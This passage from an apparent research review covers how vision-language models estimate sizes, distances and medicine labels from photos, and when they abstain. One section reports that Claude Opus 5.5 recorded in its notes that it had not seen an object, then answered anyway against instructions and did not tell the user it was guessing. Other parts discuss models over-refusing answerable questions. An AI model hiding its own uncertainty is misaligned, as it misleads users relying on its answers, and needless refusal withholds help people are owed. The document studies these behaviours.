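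A second photo did more to produce right answers. On 209 misleading views, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 25% of the time. Adding a map of the distance to each point raised this to 33%, but the share of answers that followed the false appearance also rose, from 57% to 65%. Adding a photo from a better position raised accuracy to 51%. This supports having assistants ask for another photo, as blind users and researchers have proposed.

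The difficulty is getting a model to detect when it needs another photo. When the researchers showed GPT-5.4 five views and asked which would best settle the question, it chose correctly 70.9% of the time. In a harder version, it had to either answer correctly from a misleading view, or abstain and then choose the better view. It succeeded 28.5% of the time. An app could avoid this problem by always requesting a second photo when someone asks for a size, though that would be tedious for questions that one photo can settle.

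### A high score for guessing

*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test, ActSpace-Bench, that comes closer to how someone uses an assistant while walking about. A model starts with one photo of a real room and can take up to 40 steps, seeing a new photo after each successful move. It keeps the first photo and the eight most recent. It then answers questions about distances and directions, or replies that it cannot determine the answer.

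The main results cover 962 questions. For 63 of them, the researchers had removed every photo that showed the object in question, so the model could not know the answer however far it walked. The overall score is

score = (1 − u) × share of answerable questions attempted × score on those attempts + u × share of unanswerable questions declined

Here u is the share of unanswerable questions, 63 ÷ 962, or about 6.5%. The table gives results in percent for three of the 23 models and for human annotators. The annotators did not have to explore, because the researchers gave them the most useful photos for a sample of the questions.

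| | Answerable questions attempted | Score on those attempts | Unanswerable questions declined | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 79.2 | 0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.4 | 81.5 | 33.3 | 68.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 60.8 | 87.1 | 84.1 | 55.1 |
| Humans | 98.4 | 83.9 | 81.8 | 82.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, although it declined none of the questions that had no answer. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 84.1% of them and was right more often when it answered, yet it scored 19 points lower. The scoring formula doesn't penalize wrong answers, and it gives no credit for declining an answerable question. There were so few unanswerable questions that declining all of them could add only 6.5 points.

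The ranking changes with the stakes. Opus was wrong on about 26 questions in 100 and Terra on about 8, if we treat their scores on attempted questions as the share they got right. That is only roughly accurate, because distance estimates earned partial credit. The next table applies the values of a, b and c from the rug and the two doses to these results and adds an assistant that always declines. Each figure is the average value per question.

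| Stakes | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Always declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rug | 0.48 | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| Dose, pharmacist at hand | −12.3 | −3.9 | −0.5 |
| Dose, no other source | −12.3 | −7.9 | −10.0 |

Opus is best for the rug, always declining is best when the user can ask a pharmacist, and Terra is best when the user has no other source. The test had no questions about medicines, so the figures cannot be used to predict how either model would handle a dose. They do show that a developer cannot rely on a single ranking to choose a model for both furniture and medicine.

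In 37.4% of its runs, Opus noted that it had never seen one of the objects and then answered anyway. One of its notes read "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses". The instructions told it to reply that it could not determine an answer if it lacked the information, and they did not explain the scoring. Opus may have learned to guess from tests scored in the way that Kalai and colleagues criticise, though Liu and colleagues did not examine its training. To tell the user that it was guessing, Opus would only have had to repeat what it had already written in its notes.

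Terra declined questions partly because it no longer had the earlier photos. When it had seen an object but the photo was no longer among the eight most recent, it declined 71.1% of the questions about that object. It was still accurate on the ones it answered, so declining was a reasonable response to the missing evidence. A better memory would let Terra answer more questions without making it less careful.

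A high rate of declining also doesn't necessarily show that a model can tell when it has enough evidence to answer. The open model GLM-4.6V declined 60.3% of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined about 30% of the answerable ones, whether or not it had the evidence. The human annotators did well on both kinds of question, attempting 98.4% of the answerable ones and declining 81.8% of the unanswerable ones, although their sample had only 11 unanswerable questions.

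### Doubt that does not reach the answer

Opus's notes suggest that a model can have information about its own uncertainty and leave it out of the answer. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, looked for such information inside models. They made 1,404 pairs of simulated videos of moving objects. One video in each pair showed enough to answer a question about it, while the other left out something necessary, for example because a wall hid the crucial moment or the clip stopped before a tumbling die settled. They also asked impossible questions about some complete videos.

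The 16 models seldom abstained unless the instructions mentioned it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, declining 49% of the unanswerable questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 30% and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting declined 10%. When the prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose to 83% and GPT-5's to 57%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on answerable questions stayed at 72%, and it wrongly declined only 4.2% of them.

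This did much less harm than GPT-5-mini's cautious prompt did in SpatialUncertain, probably because the standard SpatialUncertain prompt already allowed the model to abstain, so the models that would respond to permission had already done so. But in the video test, permission to abstain raised the share of answerable questions that the small open model Gemma 4 E4B wrongly declined from 2.8% to 25.6%.

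Pramono and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as it processed the videos. The classifier distinguished answerable cases from unanswerable ones well, even in types of scene it had not been trained on. In the best case, given one random example of each, it picked out the unanswerable one 91% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It did almost as well on videos where the model had confidently given an answer that the evidence could not support.

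The researchers then altered this internal signal directly and found that it affects whether the model abstains. With the prompt that allowed "I don't know", strengthening the signal raised abstentions on answerable videos from 11% to 54%, and weakening it cut abstentions on unanswerable ones from 67% to 32%. With the ordinary prompt, strengthening the signal had almost no effect, possibly because that prompt left the model no option to decline. In LLaVA, another open model, strengthening it worked with both prompts.

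Better prompts or training could get a model to use such a signal when evidence is missing. Errors caused by misleading evidence look harder to fix. When Zhang and colleagues trained a similar classifier on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it could easily recover which object looked bigger in the photo, but it did little better than chance at recovering which was actually bigger. If a model has no internal trace of the true size, it has little basis for lowering its confidence in the wrong one. An alcove photographed from one side could mislead it in the same way.

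Longer reasoning helped some models and not others. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 49% of unanswerable questions when it reasoned first and 34% when it didn't. The large Qwen3-VL model declined fewer when it reasoned first (29%, down from 38%), even though its reasoning often expressed doubt. Pramono and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-VL's training rewarded committing to an answer and did not penalise speculation.

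### How much the wording and the question matter

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found that asking a model to state its confidence can make it abstain more often. With a standard instruction about abstaining, GPT-5 correctly declined 4.9% of unanswerable questions. When it also had to state its confidence, this rose to 39.0%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 68.3% to 62.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 1.2% to 26.6% and lost 3 points of accuracy. Combining a much stronger instruction to abstain with a stated confidence raised Sonnet's rate to 56.7%.

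None of these prompts made abstention reliable. The best agreement scores across all the prompts were 0.26 for Sonnet and 0.20 for GPT-5, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

How well a model detects an unanswerable question also depends on why the question can't be answered. *Dr. No* (2026) describes one common benchmark that removes the right answer from a list of options, offers options that do not fit the question, or asks a question that does not match the image. Another swaps a noun or changes an attribute in an ordinary question. A model can catch many of these from the words or an obvious mismatch. But when a user asks for the size of an alcove from a photo with nothing of known size in it, the question fits the image and only the scale is missing. Pramono and colleagues found that models detected impossible wording, such as a question about a ball of a colour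 that was not in the video, about four times as readily as missing visual evidence. A good score on mismatched questions may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will handle sizes.

### Doubt about medical images

Models are worse at recognising their own uncertainty when an image takes expertise to read. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) asked several models, including GPT-4o-mini, to classify everyday photos blurred with random noise. Telling a model to reply "unknown" if an image was ambiguous made the answers it did give far more accurate, and in several settings nearly perfect.

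Permission to answer "unknown" also helped with a medical image when the problem was obvious. The researchers gave a small Qwen model a picture of random lines and asked whether it was a normal or an abnormal ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity. The model described a regular rhythm and called it normal. When the prompt allowed "unknown", the model recognised that the picture was not an ECG.

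Permission was not enough for images that were genuine but hard to interpret. Wang and Nalisnick found that models without specialist knowledge were less reliable at judging their own uncertainty, or failed completely. In one check, they had a model describe the same image several times and measured how much the descriptions differed. The descriptions varied a lot for noisy everyday photos, which revealed the model's uncertainty. They stayed much the same for images of galaxies on which human annotators had disagreed, so the model seemed not to detect the ambiguity.

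Questions about medicines probably include both kinds of difficulty. A blurred label is like a noisy everyday photo, and a model may well report that it cannot read a digit if it is allowed to. Telling apart two white tablets with similar stamps is more like the galaxies. For that task, the developer of a pill-identifying app could not safely rely on the model's confidence, and would do better to check the stamped code against a product database and ask for another photo if the code matched more than one product.

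## How accurately size and distance can be judged from a photo

Without a reference object in the photo, an assistant can only estimate the width of an alcove, and the case for refusing depends partly on how far off such estimates are. In tests published in 2026, people and models both missed by more than 10% most of the time, and models were worse at judging the distance between objects than the size of objects.

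### A model that never saw the photos

Meivar and colleagues photographed 70 everyday scenes, including kitchens, living rooms and desks, and measured objects in them with a tape measure. Their test, Metric VQA, has 331 questions about the objects' dimensions, which range from 0.8 to 245 cm. An answer is counted as correct if it is within 10% of the true value. One person who had not helped collect the photos estimated every dimension by eye. The researchers also gave ChatGPT 5.5 the questions without any photos.

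| | Within 10% | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Person, with the photo | 39.3% | 6.5 cm |
| ChatGPT 5.5, without the photo | 36.9% | 9.5 cm |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with the photo | 30.8% | 10.3 cm |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, with the photo | 30.8% | 10.9 cm |

The two Qwen models did best of the 12 open-weight models tested. The person got about 130 questions right and ChatGPT about 122. That gap could be due to chance, and a different person might have done better or worse. Their average errors differed more clearly. Seeing the photo seems to have helped the person avoid some large mistakes, though it rarely led to a precise answer.

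ChatGPT could do so well because the questions name the object. Anyone asked the height of a microwave can say 30 cm without looking and will often be close.

Photos help a model judge size and distance, but much less than a user would expect from an assistant that appears to be measuring. Qwen3.5-397B got 24.8% of questions right without the photos and 30.8% with them. On a larger set of 10,482 questions about nine kinds of object, such as bikes, books and cups, it got 43.6% right with the photo, while ChatGPT 5.5 got 32.4% right without it. ChatGPT 5.5 is a stronger model than the open ones, but the researchers did not test it with the photos.

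The models had almost stopped refusing, and each gave a number on at least 98% of the everyday questions. But the two best models were wrong by more than the object's true size on more than 7% of these questions, equivalent to estimating a 30 cm microwave at over 60 cm. The prompt asked for a single number, so the models had no chance to give a range.

### What the models take from the picture

To find out what the model's estimates were based on, Meivar and colleagues edited the photos and asked the same questions again. When they painted everything grey except the object in question, Qwen3-VL-235B scored slightly higher than with the whole scene (33.0% against 30.7%). When they left a different object visible instead, its score fell to 11.1%, which suggests that its estimates depended mostly on which object was visible.

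The geometry of the scene had very little effect on the models' estimates. To distort the perspective that a viewer could use to judge distance, the researchers bent the straight lines in each photo, as a strongly curved lens would. Only one of the 12 models got reliably worse. The researchers also enlarged the isolated object by 40%, and no model's typical estimate changed. Ignoring the enlargement is reasonable, because an object's real size can't be judged from its size in pixels when grey surrounds it, but ignoring the perspective of a whole room is harder to defend.

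Training on the nine kinds of object raised the scores of three smaller models by 2 to 12 points. The models had become better at the kind of guess they were already making, and the researchers found no new use of perspective when they repeated the editing tests.

Guessing from an object's usual size works for a door or a mug. Most interior doors are about 2 m tall and most mugs about 10 cm, so an assistant that recognises the object can give a useful figure, and refusing would be overcautious. The method fails for a gap, a hole or a drop, because these have no usual size. The questions in Metric VQA are about objects, so its scores probably overstate how well the same models would do on an alcove. The method can also fail for familiar objects, because a person is more likely to ask about a fridge when it looks unusually narrow, and then the usual size is wrong.

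*ReVSI* (2026), a test of spatial skills that uses videos of rooms, includes an extreme case of guessing an object's size from its name. The researchers asked models for the sizes of objects in completely black videos and told them to answer from the visual evidence. Scores run from 0 to 100, and an estimate that is 12% off gets 80, one that is 22% off gets 60, and one that is more than 50% off gets 0. InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, scored 48.6 on the black videos and 70.2 on the real ones. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.3 on the black videos and 68.6 on the real ones, so a model can do well at this task without inventing plausible sizes for things it can't see.

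### The same wrong distance from every side

Bhat and Yamasaki (2026), in *Consistent Yet Wrong*, found that models can give consistent but wrong distances from photos taken at different positions. They asked models for the distance in metres between two objects or regions, using 176 pairs in 80 indoor and outdoor scenes, with each pair visible from two to ten camera positions. A user who photographs the alcove twice therefore can't be sure the width is right just because the assistant gives the same figure both times.

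The true distance stays the same when the camera moves, so an accurate model gives steady answers. Many of the models, however, gave steady answers because they kept repeating the same few figures. The next table shows what share of each model's answers was its most common figure. ZoeDepth is a metric depth estimation model, not a chatbot. It predicts the distance in metres to each point in an image.

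| Model | Average error | Share of answers that were the most common figure |
|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth | 4.6 m | 1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.2 m | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.4 m | 40% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.8 m | 56% |

Much of the error comes from long distances in street scenes. In real rooms, the best model's average error was 0.58 m, though this is based on only 72 questions.

The researchers also looked at pairs of views for which Qwen2-VL-7B had given the same distance. The model's internal activity differed between the two views, so the change of viewpoint had affected its processing but not its answer. The models studied are small, open and older than the ones in current assistants, and larger models may repeat the same figures less often. Still, a second photo is useful when it shows something new, such as a reference object, and getting "95 cm" twice is weak evidence that the alcove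 is 95 cm wide.

### Whether one thing fits between two others

Newer and stronger models make a different mistake, which applies directly to the cabinet. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) showed models computer-generated scenes of coloured blocks on a flat floor and asked whether statements about them were true. In one scene, a pink cube looks far too wide for a gap between two other objects because it is nearer the camera. The cube spans 132 pixels in the image and the gap only 60. The cube's actual width in the scene is 1.12 units and the gap's is 1.85, so the cube would pass through easily. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all replied that it wouldn't fit.

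Dan chose the statements so that comparing widths in the picture gave the right answer exactly half the time, so a model that did only this would score 50%. The table shows the percentage of right answers about fitting through gaps in the medium-difficulty scenes. Each row covers 30 statements.

| The object | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits and looks it | 100 | 97 | 100 |
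| Is too wide and looks it | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Fits but looks too wide | 53 | 20 | 57 |
| Is too wide but looks as if it fits | 83 | 47 | 43 |

The last row matters most to someone buying furniture, because a wrong answer there means buying something that doesn't fit. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were wrong on more than half of the statements in that row, and Opus on about one in six. All three were almost always right when the picture gave the right impression, so a user who tried a few easy cases would trust them too much.

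These results come from a low reasoning setting. At a high setting, GPT-5.5's combined accuracy on the two rows of misleading pictures rose from 33% to 57%, and the gap between Opus's scores on honest and misleading pictures shrank from 32 points to 10. An assistant that spends longer on such a question will probably give a better answer, though not a dependable one.

When the models were given each object's position on the floor as numbers, with a definition of each relation, they could reason about gaps and got 99% to 100% of all the statements right. They had trouble working out the layout from the picture. When Dan asked them to draw the scene from above, they put most objects in the right order from near to far but made the scene too shallow. GPT-5.5's maps kept 61% of the true depth relative to width, and Opus's kept 83%. At those rates, a room 4 m wide and 5 m long would be about 3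 m long in GPT-5.5's map and a little over 4 m long in Opus's.

People also underestimate depth. Dan compares Opus's maps with older experiments in which people judged shapes on the ground in real scenes, and finds that Opus and the people corrected for perspective to a similar degree. He did not show his own pictures to people, so nobody knows how they would have scored on them.

The test with blocks on a bare floor lacked the familiar objects that help in judging distance in a real room. On 600 ordinary photos from another test, the same three models did much better, correctly judging which of two objects was closer to a third 90% to 95% of the time. But most of their mistakes, from 74% to 98% depending on the model, were on the 119 photos where the closer object looked farther away. Someone asking whether a cabinet will fit in an alcove can avoid this problem by placing the cabinet in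 line with the front of the alcove before taking the photo, so that both are the same distance from the camera.

### Current models beside people

The best-known comparison with people, *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024), uses video. It introduced VSI-Bench, which has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor spaces. Video should make measuring easier than a single photo does, because it shows a room from many positions. On a sample of 400 questions, people averaged 79 out of 100 across eight tasks.

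People measured much worse than their average score of 79 across all eight tasks suggests. They scored between 94 and 100 on the five tasks that involve no measuring, such as counting objects or planning a route. If they averaged 97 on those, they averaged only about 49 on the three measuring tasks ((8 × 79 − 5 × 97) ÷ 3).

*ReVSI* is a corrected version of VSI-Bench. It reports wrong answers in the original, including impossible heights for doors and windows, and replaces them with new measurements of the rooms and objects and new questions. The table gives scores on the original test before the slash and on the corrected one after it. The first row shows what a model would score by giving the most common answer every time.

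| | Distance between objects | Object size | Room size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 32.0 / 40.1 | 29.9 / 17.4 | 33.1 / 20.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 / 41.5 | 64.6 / 73.9 | 59.0 / 63.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3 / 54.7 | 73.0 / 79.3 | 47.4 / 51.9 |

On the original test, GPT-5.2 averages 52 over the three tasks and Gemini 3 Pro 53, so models from late 2025 could measure from video about as well as people. That level of accuracy would still be too low for buying a cabinet. The comparison is rough because people answered only a sample of the questions and the faulty answers would have lowered everyone's scores.

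The distance scores are worrying because GPT-5.2 barely did better than giving the same answer every time, although it beat that baseline by far on object size. The likely reason, as Metric VQA suggests, is that a model can estimate a fridge's size from the word "fridge", but can't tell from the words "fridge" and "table" how far apart the two are. An alcove is also a space between two things, so the distance score is probably the better guide to how well a model would judge its size.

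More recent models have not solved this. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) counted an estimate as correct if it was within 10% or 10 cm of the true distance, whichever was larger. No model got more than 34% of the distance questions right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 27.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much older model, got 33.3%, but there were only about 80 questions, so the order of these two means little.

*BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on single images. Each model was given the camera's focal length and asked to place a three-dimensional box around an object, such as the biggest mug on a table. Gemini 4 Carbon came first, scoring 72.6% for marking where objects were in the flat image and 12.4% for placing the boxes in space. In the image, the boxes were usually centred on the right object, but they were often too near or too far by more than the object's own size. Knowing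 the focal length didn't help enough, because a small object nearby can still look the same as a large one farther away.

The 12.4% score may understate how well the model judges distance, because it depends on how much the predicted box overlaps the true one. If a mug 10 cm across stands 80 cm from the camera, a 12.5% error in distance moves the box by 10 cm, its full width, and the overlap drops to zero, though many users would be happy with an estimate that close.

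People outperform models most clearly when the question supplies some real lengths. *Metric-Bench* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models a single photo of a room, along with the true measurements of several objects in it, and asked for the size or position of another object. People came within about 25% of the correct answer on 79% of the questions, compared with 40% for GPT-5-mini and 33% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both are smaller, cheaper models from 2025, and a current leading model might do better.

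The researchers also trained their own model for this task, and it beat both. Yet it gained almost nothing from the measurements in the question, scoring 47.6 without any, 48.6 with four and 46.9 with five. Likewise, following the advice to put a bank card in the photo makes an accurate answer possible, but a model may ignore the card and guess as it would without one. An assistant that asks for a card should count the pixels, do the division and show its working so that the user can see that it used the card.

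### Handing the measuring to other software

Models reason well about a layout once they have the measurements, so one remedy is to get those from software built for measuring. Grange and Glantz (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, tried this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on room videos from *ReVSI*. Given a question, the model calls a tool with the name of an object, such as "sofa". A detector then draws a three-dimensional box around the object, measured in metres. Another tool places boxes from different video frames on one map, and a short program, rather than the model, calculates the distance between the nearest surfaces.

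The table gives the same partial-credit score as before, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Distance between objects | Object size |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| With a weak detector (Cube R-CNN) | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| With the best detector (WildDet3D) | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| With perfect boxes | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The best detector greatly improved distance estimates but barely changed size estimates, because distance depends mostly on where the boxes are, while an object's size is the longest side of its box, which was typically 14.3% off. Suppose a sofa 2 m long and a table 1 m long stand end to end with their centres 4 m apart. The gap between them is 4 − 1 − 0.5 = 2.5 m. If the detector makes both boxes 14% too long, the calculated gap is 4 − 1.14 − 0.57 = 2.29 m, which is only 8% off, while the sofa's length is 14% off.

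This advantage disappears when the gap is narrow. If the same centres are only 2 m apart, the true gap is 50 cm and the calculated one is 29 cm, an error of 42%. *ReVSI* leaves out distances under 1 m, so the improvement to 0.74 does little to show whether an assistant can judge if something will fit between a sofa and a table.

When given perfect bounding boxes, the model nearly always answered correctly, so it was using the tools well and the remaining errors came mainly from the detector. Weak detectors made its answers worse. One combination of tools that relied on estimated depth sometimes placed indoor objects much too far away, in one case by more than 10 km. An assistant with such tools should check for impossible results and, when it finds one, give a rough estimate instead or ask for another photo.

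The experiment also gave the tools help that an ordinary user's photo would not. Grange and Glantz had the camera's exact position for every frame, and they used the true boxes to choose the frames that showed each object best. The camera's position matters less for two objects in a single photo, since both boxes share one viewpoint, but the detector still has to estimate the scale.

In *CityToolVQA*, Yu, Nie and colleagues (2026) found that similar tools also helped with images of cities taken from low-flying aircraft. Their software outlines the object, combines the outline with a map of the distance to each point, and calculates the requested length before the model answers. This raised the accuracy of ten open models by 12.7 to 36.9 percentage points on questions that needed a number or a clock direction.

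Tools that work only on the picture can achieve much less. Dan gave Opus 5.5 a zoom tool and the ability to run code on the pixels, which narrowed the difference between honest and misleading pictures by only about 5 points across all kinds of statement. Supplying exact measurements as text did more, but which measurements helped depended on the model. On the statements about gaps, a list of pixel measurements cut Opus's difference from 32 points to 15 but left GPT-5.5's about the same, at 68 points against 65. Adding each object's distance from the camera, which a phone's depth sensor could supply, cut GPT-5.5's to 17. But extra numbers don't always help. When Grange and Glantz added the camera's specifications to the prompt as text, Qwen3.5-4B's distance score fell from 0.46 to 0.17.

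### How much error each use allows

Whether these errors matter depends on what the user will do with the number. They matter least when choosing a rug. Suppose a shop sells rugs 120, 160 and 200 cm wide, and the 160 cm one would suit the room. Any estimate between 140 and 180 cm leads to the right rug, so an error of up to 12.5% is harmless. In Metric VQA, the person came within 10% on 39% of questions, and the best open models did so on 31%. At those rates, an estimate by eye would pick the right rug somewhat less than half the time. When wrong, it would usually be only one size out, and that rug would still cover the floor or could be returned. This much error is acceptable, so an assistant that refuses to suggest a rug size is being over-cautious.

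Whether a photo is enough to tell if the cabinet will fit depends on the margin. A 90 cm cabinet in a 92 cm alcove leaves 2 cm, or about 2% of the width, and neither people nor models come close to that accuracy from an ordinary photo. The assistant should therefore ask for a tape measurement, or at least a photo with a card held flat across the front of the opening. If the cabinet is 60 cm wide and the assistant estimates the same alcove at 92 cm, the true width would have to be about 35% smaller than the estimate before the cabinet failed to fit. The assistant can fairly say that the cabinet will almost certainly fit, but it should still suggest measuring, because errors that large do happen.

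Guiding a blind walker to a kerb allows much less error, and a mistake can cause a fall. Even so, in Kim, An and colleagues (2025), *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, a panel of six blind and low-vision people preferred directions with distances in metres or steps to general warnings to watch out for cars. The same paper cites surveys in which about 40% of legally blind people reported an accident or fall at least once a month.

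None of these studies measured errors in the distance to a kerb, so the closest evidence comes from rooms and street scenes. In real rooms, the best average error Bhat and Yamasaki found was 0.58 m, which is most of a walking step. In their street scenes, average errors were 8 m or more, although many of those distances were far longer than the few metres that matter at a kerb. Someone who keeps walking at 1 m per second during a three-second wait for a reply will also be 3 m closer to the kerb than the photo shows. Such estimates are therefore not accurate enough for deciding where to put a foot. An assistant can still usefully report that there is a kerb ahead, probably a few steps away, as long as the walker finds the edge with a cane or a guide dog.

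Wounds stay still and can be photographed close up, but they have no usual size for a model to base an estimate on. The aim is often to find out whether the wound is shrinking. If a round wound goes from 4.0 cm across to 3.6 cm in a week, its width has fallen by 10% and its area by 19% (1 − 0.9²). A method that is often more than 10% off can miss that change or show growth instead. A model that tends to repeat the same figure would be worse still, since it could give "about 4 cm" every week while the wound doubled in area.

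None of these tests included wounds, but errors as large as the ones they found would make it impossible to track a wound reliably. A paper ruler laid beside the wound, in the same plane and square to the camera, gives the assistant a scale in each photo. If the ruler shows 50 pixels to the centimetre and the wound spans 180 pixels, the wound is 3.6 cm across, and a three-pixel error in measuring its span changes the result by less than a millimetre.

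## How accurate and how safe answers about medicines are

A ruler shows the scale of a wound in a photo, but most questions about medicines don't need one because the number the user wants is already on the packet. The assistant can still misread that number, mistake one pill for another, get a fact about a drug wrong, or give advice that doesn't suit the person. Someone who sets an insulin dose from a photo of a meal faces several of these risks, as well as the difficulty of judging the meal's size.

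### Labels in clear and flawed photos

*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans who use AI to describe images. Of these, 39 (45%) said they would usually or almost always rely on AI to read a medicine label, although several of the tools warn against this.

The researchers then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,859 photos of household products that blind people had taken. Sighted people could describe the product in every photo. On photos without flaws, the best model identified 98% of the products correctly. On photos with blur, bad framing or rotation, GPT-4.1 did best and identified 75%, but its accuracy fell to 69% when a photo had more than one flaw.

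Rounded labels, such as those on cans, and panels of dense text also made errors more likely. Many medicine bottles have both. One person in the survey complained that AI would not read "all instructions on rounded bottles like eye drop bottles". Another had heard names of medicines completely different from the ones on the packet. A third became suspicious only because a prescription was taking too long to finish, and rang the pharmacy to check.

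The invented thresholds for a dose were 97% with a pharmacist at hand and 78% with nobody else to ask. Accuracy on clear photos is just above the first, and accuracy on flawed photos is just below the second. The assistant should therefore read out the label when the photo is clear and ask for another photo when it is flawed. This comparison favours the models, because a logo or a colour can help them identify a product but not read the number of tablets. Newer models probably read better, but flawed photos may be the usual case. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 265 photos of medicine packages taken by blind people, in which only 46% were legible.

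### Handwritten prescriptions

Handwriting is much harder to read than print. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) gave four leading models 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics, three times each, and asked them to fill in a form. In the next table, the score for medicines falls when a model leaves something out or gets something wrong, and near misses get no credit. The two middle columns cover the whole form, including symptoms and the doctor's details. All figures are percentages except those in the last column.

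| Model | Score for medicines | Clear entries left blank | Empty entries filled in | Invented medicines or ingredients per prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 58 | 11 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 12 | 17 | 0.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 49 | 14 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47 | 11 | 21 | 0.9 |

Every model left out some legible entries and invented content for some empty ones. Claude Opus 5 left out the fewest legible entries but invented content for a fifth of the empty ones. GPT-5.6 did well on both measures, so a model can avoid inventing content without leaving out many more legible entries.

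GPT-5.6 also left entries blank more often when the writing was hard to read (22%, twice its rate for clear entries). Among the entries it tried, it earned 63% of the possible credit on the hard-to-read ones and 78% on the clear ones. So its blanks did track difficulty, but only loosely, since human annotators had managed to read all the hard-to-read entries.

These scores don't apply to a printed Tylenol label. They matter most where a patient leaves the clinic with only a handwritten sheet. Somil and colleagues conclude that none of the four models is close to ready for use in that setting.

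Improving the photo, or how software processes it, may help more than improving the model. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes an app that reads prescriptions on the phone itself and applies a confidence threshold of 0.87 to the text it recognises. In November 2026 its developers replaced two small language models with a larger one that can process the image, and at the same time corrected how the software cropped tilted lines of writing from the photo. The cropping correction produced most of the improvement in reading handwriting. The developers considered lowering the threshold but kept it at 0.87.

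### A tablet without its packet

Most published tests of pill identification concern software built for that task, so they give only a rough idea of how well a chatbot would do. In *CNN-Based Automatic Tablet Classification Using a Vibration-Controlled Bowl Feeder*, a classifier trained on photos of tablets identified them correctly 88.8% of the time. The classifier was wrong up to 55% of the time when a tablet lay with its stamped side down or the stamp had worn away.

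Even 88.8% accuracy is poor for someone sorting a day's medicines. If a person takes five different tablets and the errors are independent, the software gets all five right only 55% of the time (0.888⁵).

Packaging helps identify a medicine if the photo shows the back of the pack. *Application of Generative Artificial Intelligence Models for Accurate Prescription Label Identification* describes an older system that recognised blister packs from the back with 96.26% accuracy. From the front, it confused packs that look alike, such as those of Ritalin, a stimulant, and atenolol, a heart drug. An assistant that gets a photo of the front should ask for one of the back.

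Knowing what the person takes can help too. *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety*, a systematic review of 91 studies, found nine that combined photos with other information, such as the stamped code, the packaging or the patient's prescription. A chatbot could similarly ask for a list of the user's medicines, since it is easier to tell six known tablets apart than to pick one out of thousands. The list can mislead if the tablet in the photo belongs to someone else or the pharmacy supplied the wrong one, so the assistant should be able to answer that the tablet matches nothing on the list.

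### From a brand name to an ingredient

The Indian prescriptions also tested the models' knowledge of medicines, because doctors there usually write only a brand name and the models had to supply the active ingredient. Somil and colleagues found that the models named wrong ingredients more often than they invented medicines. The models may have learned less about Indian brands than about American ones such as Tylenol, in which case American users should expect better results.

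If an assistant misidentifies a pill or gets a medicine's ingredients wrong, its later answers about that medicine are unreliable. For example, it can't warn someone against taking acetaminophen from two products at once unless it knows which cold remedies contain it.

Packets of non-prescription medicines list their active ingredients, so the assistant can often ask for a photo of that list instead of relying on what it knows about the brand.

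### What the label cannot tell about the person

A medicine's leaflet gives the rule for a missed dose, but it can't show whether the person asking really missed the dose or took it and forgot. The best recent evidence on this kind of missing information comes from wound care. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) had 73 skin cancer patients practise changing a dressing with a voice assistant that a researcher secretly operated. Of the 160 questions that needed a reply, 67 (41.9%), including "Is this the tape?", depended on information the instructions couldn't supply, such as what the patient was holding or had already done.

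The researchers then put the patients' questions to seven language models. Without the instructions, an average of 68% of the models' replies contained errors. With the full procedure and a four-page clinical handout, this fell to 55%, and the best model still made errors in 39% of its replies. Giving the models all 14 steps also caused 35 replies to start moving the patient on to a later step before anyone had established that the current one was finished, while only 7 stopped doing so. Telling the models to avoid such errors reduced them but did not eliminate them.

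GPT-4o graded the answers, and two people checked a sample of the grades. None of the questions was about a medicine, but a model given a medicine's leaflet could easily make the same mistake by accepting that a dose was missed and going straight to the advice for missed doses.

Bali and colleagues argue against simply refusing when facts are missing, because many of the patients' questions would then go unanswered. The assistant can help the person find the missing facts. For example, if someone started a pack of 28 tablets on the morning of 1 March and takes one each morning, 18 should be left on the evening of 10 March. If there are 19, they have missed one. A blind person can count the tablets left in a blister pack by touch.

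Children's medicines need a calculation as well:

volume of liquid = child's weight × dose per kilogram ÷ strength of the liquid

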